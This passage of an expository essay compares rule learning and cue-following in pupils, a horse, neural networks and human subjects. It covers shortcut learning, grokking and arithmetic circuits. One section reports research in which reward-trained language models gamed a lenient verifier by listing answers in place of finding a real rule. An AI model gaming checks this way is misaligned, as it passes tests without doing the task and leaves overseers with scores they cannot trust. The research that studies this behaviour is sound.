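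Erlwanger gives no breakdown of Benny's test marks, so we cannot tell how many came from sound methods and how many from adjusting answers to the key. Because the study covers only one boy, it also cannot show how common such cases are, however often it is cited. Leatham and Winiecke found 253 publications that cite it, containing 311 references to it, and 79 of those references made the point that right answers do not imply understanding. The study supports that claim well, since one such pupil is enough to show that it can happen.

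### Clever Hans and the teacher's password

Benny knew that he was trying to match a key. A learner can also pick up a cue that the teacher gives unknowingly. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught him arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and von Osten gave him food for right answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed slightly as they watched the hoof and relaxed when it reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax. The food depended on the number of taps, so Hans could earn it as well by watching the questioner as by doing the sum.

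Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* describes something similar in classrooms. A metal plate stands beside a radiator, but the side facing away from the heat feels warmer than the near side, and a teacher asks the class to explain this. A pupil who says "I don't know" gets no credit. The teacher has mentioned heat conduction, convection and radiant heat this term, so one pupil says, "Maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky argues that this is a guess at a password and expresses no belief about the plate, because it doesn't lead the pupil to expect anything. Someone who could use the equation for heat conduction would expect the near side to be warmer, and so would notice that something was odd.

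A physicist and a pupil who doesn't understand the physics can give the same answer in the same words, and a teacher who marks only the words has to give them the same mark. Yudkowsky thinks learners themselves often can't tell whether they understand an answer or have only learned the words. At nine he was proud of knowing that light was waves, though he had no idea what physicists meant by a wave.

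One reader objected in the comments that the pupil does have a proper belief, but about the teacher. The reader argued that a pupil who wants an acceptable grade for little effort is responding sensibly to the incentives, may know full well that he or she doesn't understand heat conduction, and shouldn't be blamed for a badly designed system. Another commenter doubted that pupils see their own ignorance so clearly, and the first reader came to think that both kinds of pupil probably exist.

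The objection seems right about incentives. In the 95-against-90 example, a learner who cares only about marks on that set of problems should use the cue. But that doesn't mean the learner knows what is going on. Benny knew he was trying to match the answer key, and he still believed his methods were sound. Even an accurate belief about what the teacher wants doesn't help someone standing next to the radiator without a teacher.

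### Shortcuts in neural networks

Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, also learn from marked answers. In the most common form of training, a network produces an answer to each example, and the training procedure adjusts the values to bring that answer closer to the correct one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of how this goes wrong. It defines a *shortcut* as a way of reaching answers that works on test data similar to the training data but fails on test data that differ systematically.

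In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore get every picture right by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. This one learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the answer.

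The training pictures could not have shown the network that people wanted it to use shape. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because researchers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue in one is also in the other. Geirhos and colleagues add that a bigger collection rarely removes the cue. For example, if most photographs of cows show them on grass, a collection of a million cow photographs will also show most of them on grass.

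Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their network learned position rather than shape because networks learn whatever is easiest. What is easy, they point out, depends on the network's design, its data, the measure of error and the method of adjustment. Their network could treat each part of the picture differently. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. They also note that the usual measure of error makes a network more likely to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. Psychologists know a related effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts it just as well.

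### The Covid X-ray models

The X-ray model that Vandenburgh used to illustrate luck has a real counterpart. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect Covid in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learned.

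The problem began with the data, which came from two sources. The 408 images of Covid patients came from an online collection assembled largely from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 images of patients without Covid came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images or the way patients stood, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek explained to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where he was studying, that a system can then learn to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

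The source of an image was a cue that matched the right answer 100 percent of the time. Reading the lungs could hardly be as accurate, because some infected patients have X-rays with no visible sign of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. They tested particular cues by editing the images. Radiographers place a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and the marker style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the patient's collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of Covid.

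DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Using simpler networks did not help, and neither did counting as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of Covid. The networks did use the lungs to some extent, but the researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

Better data may help, though perhaps not reliably. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on Spanish images alone, with both groups of patients from the same region, and these networks too did badly on images from elsewhere. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in a popular open collection of Covid X-rays but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

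### Rewarding only the outcome

Developers now train many large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on problems with answers that a computer can check. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model writes out some working and a final answer, a checking program gives a reward if the answer is right, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned rewards. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the checking program marks the answer without checking the working, as Benny's aide did.

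Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a theory of why such training leads to shortcuts. They divide what a problem contains into the reasoning feature *C*, which determines the answer, the shortcut feature *S*, which merely goes with it in training, and irrelevant noise. The theory rests on two main assumptions:

- On the training problems, *S* predicts the reward so well that someone who knew *S* would learn nothing more about the reward from *C*.
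- *S* is much easier to learn than *C*, in the sense that a model starting from scratch needs far fewer examples to learn it.

Under the screening assumption, a model can earn nearly all the available reward by using *S* alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that training favours this solution over one that also uses *C*, because both earn about the same reward and *S* is easier to learn. The final model would contain no information about *C* beyond what *S* supplies.

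The assumptions imply that the shortcut solution exists, but the claim that training will find it depends on a general tendency of training to favour what is easy, which the proof does not derive from how training works. The paper also acknowledges that its conclusion weakens if the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple. The 95-against-90 example makes a weaker assumption in one respect, because its cue fails on 5 percent of problems. The rule would help on those problems, but the cue still gives more right answers because the learner makes mistakes in applying the rule.

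A second result sets a minimum error that holds however many training examples there were. If η is the share of all problem types on which the shortcut works, and δ is the smallest average error on the rest, the average error on a broad set of new problems is at least (1 − η)δ. The subtraction pupil is a good example. With random units digits, taking the smaller digit from the larger works on 55 percent of sums and is wrong on all the others, so the error rate stays at 45 percent even after a thousand more worksheets without borrowing.

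To test the theory, Chen, Zhang and colleagues took 472 competition-style mathematics problems and had another AI model rewrite them with altered rules. A problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They compared models trained with rewards for final answers with models trained with rewards for each step.

| Model | Answer rewards: usual rules | Answer rewards: altered rules | Step rewards: usual rules | Step rewards: altered rules |
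|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The models did about equally well on the usual problems, but when the rules changed, the ones rewarded for their answers got worse by far more than the others. These models often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one.

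This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The "shortcut" in the experiment is the standard order of operations, which the models knew before this training. In ordinary problems it is part of what makes the answers correct, not a cue. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can set aside a familiar rule when told to, not whether it learned a cue in place of a rule. The results also compare the two kinds of reward only with each other, so they do not show whether answer rewards caused the weakness or left an existing one in place. All three models are small, and the experiment did not include the largest ones, which have over 100 billion parameters.

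*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment. Models were given descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separated them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program checked whether the rule sorted those trains correctly. But a bare list, "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", also passes this check, though it is useless for any other train.

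The researchers trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one with a lenient checker that accepted such lists and the other with a strict checker that renamed the trains before checking, so that lists failed and real rules still worked. Halfway through the first run, the reward from the lenient checker began to exceed what the strict checker would have given, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the checker, so the lenient checker caused the model to produce lists.

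Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI, gave answers of this kind on 368 of 1,000 tasks, while the larger GPT-5 did so on 4. Models without this sort of reward training gave none, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Some reward-trained models also gave none. Across all the models, 40 of these answers came on the easier half of the tasks and 458 on the harder half. We would expect this from the 95-against-90 example, since the shortcut gains most where the rule is hardest to carry out.

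### When answer rewards favour the rule

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from a different assumption and reach the opposite conclusion. The training method they study compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to a right answer, correct reasoning scores above the average and incorrect reasoning below it, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

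The theorem applies to the 95-against-90 example, even though the example appears to reverse its assumption. If a learner uses the rule and the cue equally often, the average score is 92.5 percent. Attempts at the rule score only 90 percent, so training would make them rarer. But Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it contains no mistakes, so an attempt at the rule with a slip counts as incorrect. Out of 100 attempts, 45 are flawless uses of the rule, and all of them give the right answer. The other 55 are 5 slips and 50 uses of the cue, of which 47.5 are right on average. Correct reasoning therefore gives the right answer 100 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for incorrect reasoning.

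Both calculations are correct, but a learner can only choose to attempt the rule, not to apply it without mistakes, and attempts still earn less reward on average than following the cue. Rewarding flawless attempts makes mistakes rarer, while the lower average reward makes the learner less likely to try the rule at all. Whether the learner keeps using the rule depends on which effect is faster, and the theorem doesn't show which is faster.

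The evidence on actual training is mixed. Wen and colleagues compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after training that rewarded right answers, and used another model to judge its reasoning. After training, it was more likely to produce at least one attempt with both a right answer and correct reasoning, whether it had one try at a problem or 1,024. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20 to 40 percent of right answers from various models rested on flawed reasoning. In a simulation of training, such answers were most common early and then declined, which suggests they can be a stage on the way to sound methods. But rewarding them can also make the flawed reasoning persist, according to the same study.

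In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's written working affected its answer. They cut the working short at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. Rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers generally improved its accuracy, but on 19 of 40 tasks the working came to affect the answer less. On tasks where the working ended up having little effect, training the model to answer without any working gave similar accuracy. The model may still have carried out a sound procedure without writing it down, so this does not prove that it had learned a cue. On the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the working reliably came to affect the answer more.

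## What rules and patterns look like inside a neural network

Two neural networks with the same score may have used different methods, just as two pupils may. But researchers can look inside a network by reading all its adjustable values, recording what each neuron (a small calculating unit) does on a given problem, and switching parts off to see which answers change. Inspection is therefore one possible test of what a network has learned. It is slow, and researchers have made the most progress with tiny networks that do only one kind of arithmetic problem.

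### Addition on a clock

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 is 14 and we subtract 12 when the sum passes 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and the network trained on 30 percent of them, about 3,800. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. The network scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counted as its answer.

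The network soon got all the training problems right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, its accuracy on unseen problems jumped to nearly 100 percent. Such delayed jumps, which Alethea Power and colleagues had reported in 2022, are called *grokking*, from Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher found the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

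### The algorithm, worked by hand

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing after the jump. It treats each number as an angle. A full turn stands for 113, so the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* is 360/113, or about 3.2 degrees. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on a circle. It then combines the two positions using formulas from school trigonometry:

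- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by turning back through the angle *wc* and taking the cosine of the remaining angle, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the *c* that equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by exactly 113. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the same point.

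We can check this on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

Two o'clock scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock each score 0.87, so a small error could change which hour scores highest. Doing the same sum on a second circle that turns faster, then adding up the scores, fixes this. In the table, the second circle turns 150 degrees for each hour.

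| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° an hour | Score at 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network used five circles, which turned 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the basic one. The right answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113 is 13. On the basic circle alone, 13 would score 1 and the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2, so the right answer's lead over 14 grows from 0.002 to about 7.

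Experiments support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its errors grew significantly. When they kept only those five, its measure of error fell by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main calculating layer with trigonometric formulas without changing its accuracy.

The procedure is a rule in the strict sense, but the parts that carry it out are imprecise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simpler type of network, each neuron handles one frequency and gives a noisy signal. The neurons' errors cancel out across the group, much as individual errors do in a majority vote.

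### A sudden jump after slow preparation

The memorised table and the algorithm both answer all the training problems correctly. The networks switched to the algorithm because training also included weight decay, which penalises large values inside the network, and the algorithm works with smaller values than the table needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched, and with less of it they took much longer. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training problems, the delay disappeared, and accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose together.

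Tests on altered copies of the network throughout training showed when the algorithm appeared. Some copies kept only the five frequencies, and others kept everything else. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, though its results on seen and unseen problems stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised material shrank and accuracy on unseen problems jumped. The algorithm had formed well before this jump, but according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers had been masking it.

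*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the network as a mixture of two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises, and assumes that no third kind matters for this task. A test score shows only which of the two has more influence on the network's answers.

### The algorithm in networks that fail

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for the algorithm in networks that had not yet generalised and in some that never did. These networks had a single layer of 256 neurons and were trained to add modulo 97. Some were trained only on correct answers. For others, Swaroop replaced 5 to 30 percent of the training answers with wrong ones, which the networks memorised along with the correct ones.

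In most of the neurons, the connection strength rises and falls in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Swaroop measured how often each neuron's main wave repeats and where it starts, discarded everything else, and then built an idealised copy of the network from perfect waves with those settings. The table shows how many unseen problems the network and the copy each got right.

| Wrong answers in training | Network when it had just memorised | Its idealised copy | Network at the end of training | Its idealised copy |
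|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

When 30 percent of the training answers were wrong, the finished networks did worse than random guessing, which would get about 1 percent right. Their idealised copies got 95.8 percent right.

The crucial settings in the copies must have come from the trained networks rather than from Swaroop's procedure, because the same procedure applied to random values gave copies that did no better than chance. Swaroop did help by making every wave clean and equally strong. With the networks' own strengths and offsets put back, copies of the newly memorised networks scored only 37 to 63 percent. The method also failed on networks built with a different neuron formula, called tanh. Their copies scored about 1 percent, even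 after the networks had learned to answer nearly every unseen problem. Swaroop tested only one task and one basic design.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This seems to conflict with the finding that the five frequencies played no part in the first 1,400 passes, but the two studies used different networks and ran different tests. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network's answers depended on the frequencies, while Swaroop tested whether an outsider could build a working algorithm from what was inside the network. A network that gets 0.40 percent right has most of the parts of the rule, but it does not have the rule because it does not compute the answers. The change from pattern to rule therefore looks sudden in the test scores but is gradual inside the network, and a network can stop partway.

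### Arithmetic from many rules of thumb

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text that happens to include sums. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of these models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's success at each arithmetic operation.

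Most of these neurons respond to something simple. For 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. The researchers could classify 91 percent of the important neurons into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning rules of thumb.

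Such a collection can give an exact answer even though each part is vague. Suppose some neurons put the answer to 226 − 68 at about 160, and others indicate that it ends in 8. If the estimate is off by no more than 4, the answer lies between 156 and 164, and only 158 fits. The same reasoning works for any subtraction, because nine consecutive numbers never include two with the same last digit. No part of the model has to borrow, because the answer's rough size depends on the rough sizes of the two numbers and its last digit on their last digits. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. For 36 + 59, one mechanism put the sum at around 92, while others indicated that it ended in 95 and in 5.

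The heuristics also overlap. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covers fell from 95 percent by only 29 points on average, because other types still pushed the model towards the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the types relevant to a problem lowered accuracy far more.

They also found that the problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics than the ones it got right, but together these heuristics contributed slightly less to the correct answer. For instance, a neuron may respond to most problems whose first number is even but miss some. No single missing step explains the model's mistakes, unlike those of the pupil who never borrows.

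The heuristics developed gradually in Pythia, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The model's arithmetic depended on these heuristics at every stage the researchers checked.

Both the clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics add up signals that are ambiguous on their own, so the contrast between them is real but easy to exaggerate. The clock algorithm gets the right sum for every pair of numbers because every circle applies the same formula to all of them. Each part of the bag of heuristics covers only some problems, and nothing guarantees that the total comes out right.

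The description also depends on the categories researchers look for, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, earlier analyses suggested that networks multiply modulo 113 by a messier method than the one they use to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the method only looked messy because of the mathematical tool researchers had used, and that the network turns multiplication into addition. We can do the same by hand modulo 7, where 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does 12. A collection of heuristics might likewise turn out to be more orderly than it looks.

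### How much carries over to larger models

Later work found some of that order. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the helix can show its size, and its position around the coil can show something that repeats, such as its last digit. Large networks therefore have a counterpart to the circles in the small ones.

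But a large model may use circles without using the clock algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters, on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Although the model represents the months in a circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the circle.

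This was shown by copying internal activity from one problem to another. When the activity for 6 + 8 was copied into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When activity from the August question was copied into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups that track repeating features of the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year. On this account, a neuron that responds to even results may be part of a shared adding mechanism.

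The model is less reliable at the last step, converting the sum into a month. For shifts of up to twelve months, it got 82 percent of the month questions right, and most mistakes came when the answer had to wrap past December. Even when the model got a month wrong, copying its internal activity into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct total 63 percent of the time. For "twenty months after October", the model could have the correct sum, 30, internally but fail to convert it to June. As in Swaroop's networks, a correct internal calculation did not guarantee a correct answer.

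*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when the model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, it estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units columns add up to 14 tens and 11 units, which is 1.51 hundreds, so 1 carries over. An error of 0.1 in that estimate would not change the carry. But if the true quantity were 0.98, an error of 0.03 could push the estimate past 1, adding a false carry and making the digit too large by one. The model's mistakes do cluster where the true quantity is close to a whole number, and the researchers could often recover the right digit from the model's internal activity. These mistakes are closer to slips in a sound method than to bugs in Brown and VanLehn's sense, though we can predict where they will occur.

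The way a model splits numbers into chunks also affects what it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition developed circular representations when they had to write long answers in chunks, because each chunk is a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer fit in one chunk, several strategies worked, and the result varied randomly depending on how training adjusted the network. Nikankin and colleagues studied numbers that fit in one chunk, and note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

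The small networks show that ordinary training can produce a general rule from examples. The mechanism also appears outside transformers that handle symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometry in a small image generator that adds pictures of letters, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. They put *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* in the same set when dividing the problems for training and testing, so the network could not succeed just by ignoring the order.

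A large model is much less certain to settle on one rule for a task. The small networks did a single task, saw a large share of all possible problems thousands of times, and trained under a penalty that favoured compact solutions. Even then, different designs and settings led to different mechanisms, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to describe with one abstract algorithm. A language model has to handle many other tasks and has room for several methods at once, and training may never push it to drop the worse ones. So far, the evidence suggests that the components carry over better than the complete algorithm.

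### Three levels of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz fit these findings into an account of understanding. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears both for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When they raised the pattern's strength to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

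*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and tracking changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model chose moves that were legal on the new board.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a procedure that generates them all. The main example is the clock algorithm, which replaces thousands of memorised sums with one method. This kind of understanding is close to having a rule, but it doesn't require understanding why the rule works. The clock network may have only the procedure, as VanLehn's novice cook has only the recipe.

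Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one model can contain all three kinds of understanding together with memorised text and crude shortcuts, in a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler heuristics are then good enough. In another experiment they describe, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning remained about as good as before.

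Other mechanisms in a model can also override a sound one. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument. Yet the models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when one of its premises is the absurd claim that all vegetations are institutions, because mechanisms that respond to content override the one that follows form. Finding a rule inside a model therefore does not show that the rule will determine its next answer.

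Beckmann and Queloz see this as a reason to trust such models less than a mind that works from a few principles. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a simpler explanation. People don't always do so, as VanLehn found with the children who could explain borrowing but still got the sums wrong.

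## How people learn rules and patterns

Researchers can look inside a small neural network to find its method, but psychologists usually have to infer a person's method from their answers. They teach the person something, change the problems, and see how the person answers. Many of the experiments use invented material, such as coloured cards or imaginary organisms, so that nobody already knows the answers.

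### Two kinds of category

In a typical category experiment, a student sees a card, presses one of two keys to put it in category A or B, and learns at once whether that was right. *Declarative Strategies Persist Under Increased Cognitive Load* (Crossley, Paul and colleagues, 2016) used 16 cards that varied in four ways. Each card had a blue or yellow background and one or two symbols, which were red or green and square or round.

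In a *rule-based* task, the student can sort every card using a short statement, such as "blue cards belong to A and yellow cards to B." In an *information-integration* task, the student has to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. Suppose a card gets one point for a blue background, one for red symbols and one for having two symbols, whatever their shape. Cards with two or three points belong to A and the rest belong to B. A blue card with one red square gets two points and goes in A, but if the square is green, the card gets only one point and goes in B.

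A student who looks only at the background will get 75 percent on the second task, because the background agrees with the majority of the three features in six of the eight possible combinations. To do better, the student has to give up a simple rule that usually works.

According to an influential theory called COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), people learn the two kinds of category with different systems. One system tries out rules that a person could state, and it depends on working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. The other gradually links what a person sees to what the person does, as in learning to ride a bicycle, and it needs immediate feedback.

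Some of the evidence comes from swapping the two answer keys after a student has learned the categories. The swap hurts performance much more in the information-integration task, as we would expect if the student had learned which key to press rather than which category each card was in. Doing a second task that occupies working memory at the same time harms rule-based learning more. Pressure to do well also affects the two tasks differently.

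Crossley and colleagues combined the first two tests. Students learned a category until they got 12 cards in a row right, and then the keys were swapped. Next they learned a new category while remembering two digits, and the keys were swapped again. Everyone who learned a rule-based category the first time coped with the swap, as did nearly everyone who learned one while remembering the digits. So the distraction slowed people down, but it does not seem to have made them learn the rule-based categories by habit.

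The experiment also tested a rival explanation, that swapping the keys does more harm in the information-integration task because that task is more complicated. If so, the swap should have hurt performance more on harder rule-based tasks than on easy ones, but the results did not follow that order. This evidence is weakened by the exclusion of 33 of the 114 students, including 15 of the 32 who had the most complex rule to learn. Most of the students excluded from the harder rule-based conditions had done badly on the digits. However, other ways of choosing whom to exclude gave the same overall result.

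Other evidence for two systems has held up less well. Early studies found that delaying feedback harmed information-integration learning but not the learning of one-feature rules. Critics then found that the difference disappeared when both tasks involved the same number of features. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* that the critics had also changed the pictures, so it was unclear which change removed the difference.

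A single system may also be able to explain the results. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes one neural network that learns in two ways, from examples in its current input and through gradual changes to its adjustable values. The network can reproduce the kind of evidence that people usually cite for separate systems, so the case for two ways of learning is stronger than the case for two systems in the brain. Pigeons learn both kinds of category equally fast.

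People can learn by feel without relying on a cue. Someone who sorts the cards correctly but cannot say why is using the three features that determine the answer, and will be right about all 16 cards.

### Extending a line beyond the data

Category tasks have only two answers, so very different methods often give the same one. Their answers can differ more in function learning, where the learner sees one number, predicts another, and gets feedback. After many trials, the experimenter asks about numbers outside the practised range.

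In 1997, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel trained people on a curve of this sort, then tested them on numbers outside the range they had practised. Some people continued the curve, while others gave answers close to those they had learned for the nearest practised numbers, as Fadler (2012) recounts in *Individual Differences in Function Learning*. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, followed this up with a V-shaped function and called the first group rule learners and the second exemplar learners (an exemplar is a remembered example).

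Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave the same task to people online. Participants imagined that they worked for NASA and had to predict how much "Beros" a Martian organism would release after absorbing a given amount of "Zebon". If *x* is the amount of Zebon, the amount of Beros is 229.2 − 2.197*x* when *x* is below 100, and 2.197*x* − 210 when it is above. In training, *x* was between 80 and 120, so the answers ranged from about 12 to 51. In the test, *x* ranged from 50 to 150 and participants received no feedback.

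Anyone who had learned the training examples could do well inside the practised range. Outside it, there were three main ways to continue.

| How the learner continues | Zebon 110 (practised range) | Zebon 130 | Zebon 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the V | 32 | 76 | 98 |
| Repeats the V as a zigzag | 32 | 32 | 10 |
| Stays near the closest remembered answer | about 32 | about 51 | about 51 |

Of 96 participants, 71 learned the training examples well enough to be included. Sixteen of them extended the V, 12 continued with a zigzag, and 43 gave fairly flat answers. Herzog and Goldwater count both the V and zigzag groups as rule learners, 28 people in total. This fairly describes how the zigzag group learned, since the training examples fit a zigzag just as well as a V. But their procedure gives wrong answers outside the practised range, so in the strict sense they have not learned the rule.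 They are much like the pupil who never borrows, whose procedure also fits every problem on the worksheet.

These figures leave out people who never mastered the training examples. In an online replication by Seow and Anderson, *Discontinuities in function learning*, only 28 of 59 people mastered them. Seven of the 28 improved abruptly, perhaps when they found a rule. Three standard models of function learning, fitted to each person's answers, never produced such a jump.

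### Is it ability, or habit?

The 2014 study found that people with more working memory were more likely to be rule learners. This is presumably because finding a rule requires holding several examples in mind and comparing them, while someone memorising examples can take them one at a time. But *Learning Introductory Biology*, a later study of university students, found that working memory and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) together accounted for only 10.4 percent of the variation in learner type.

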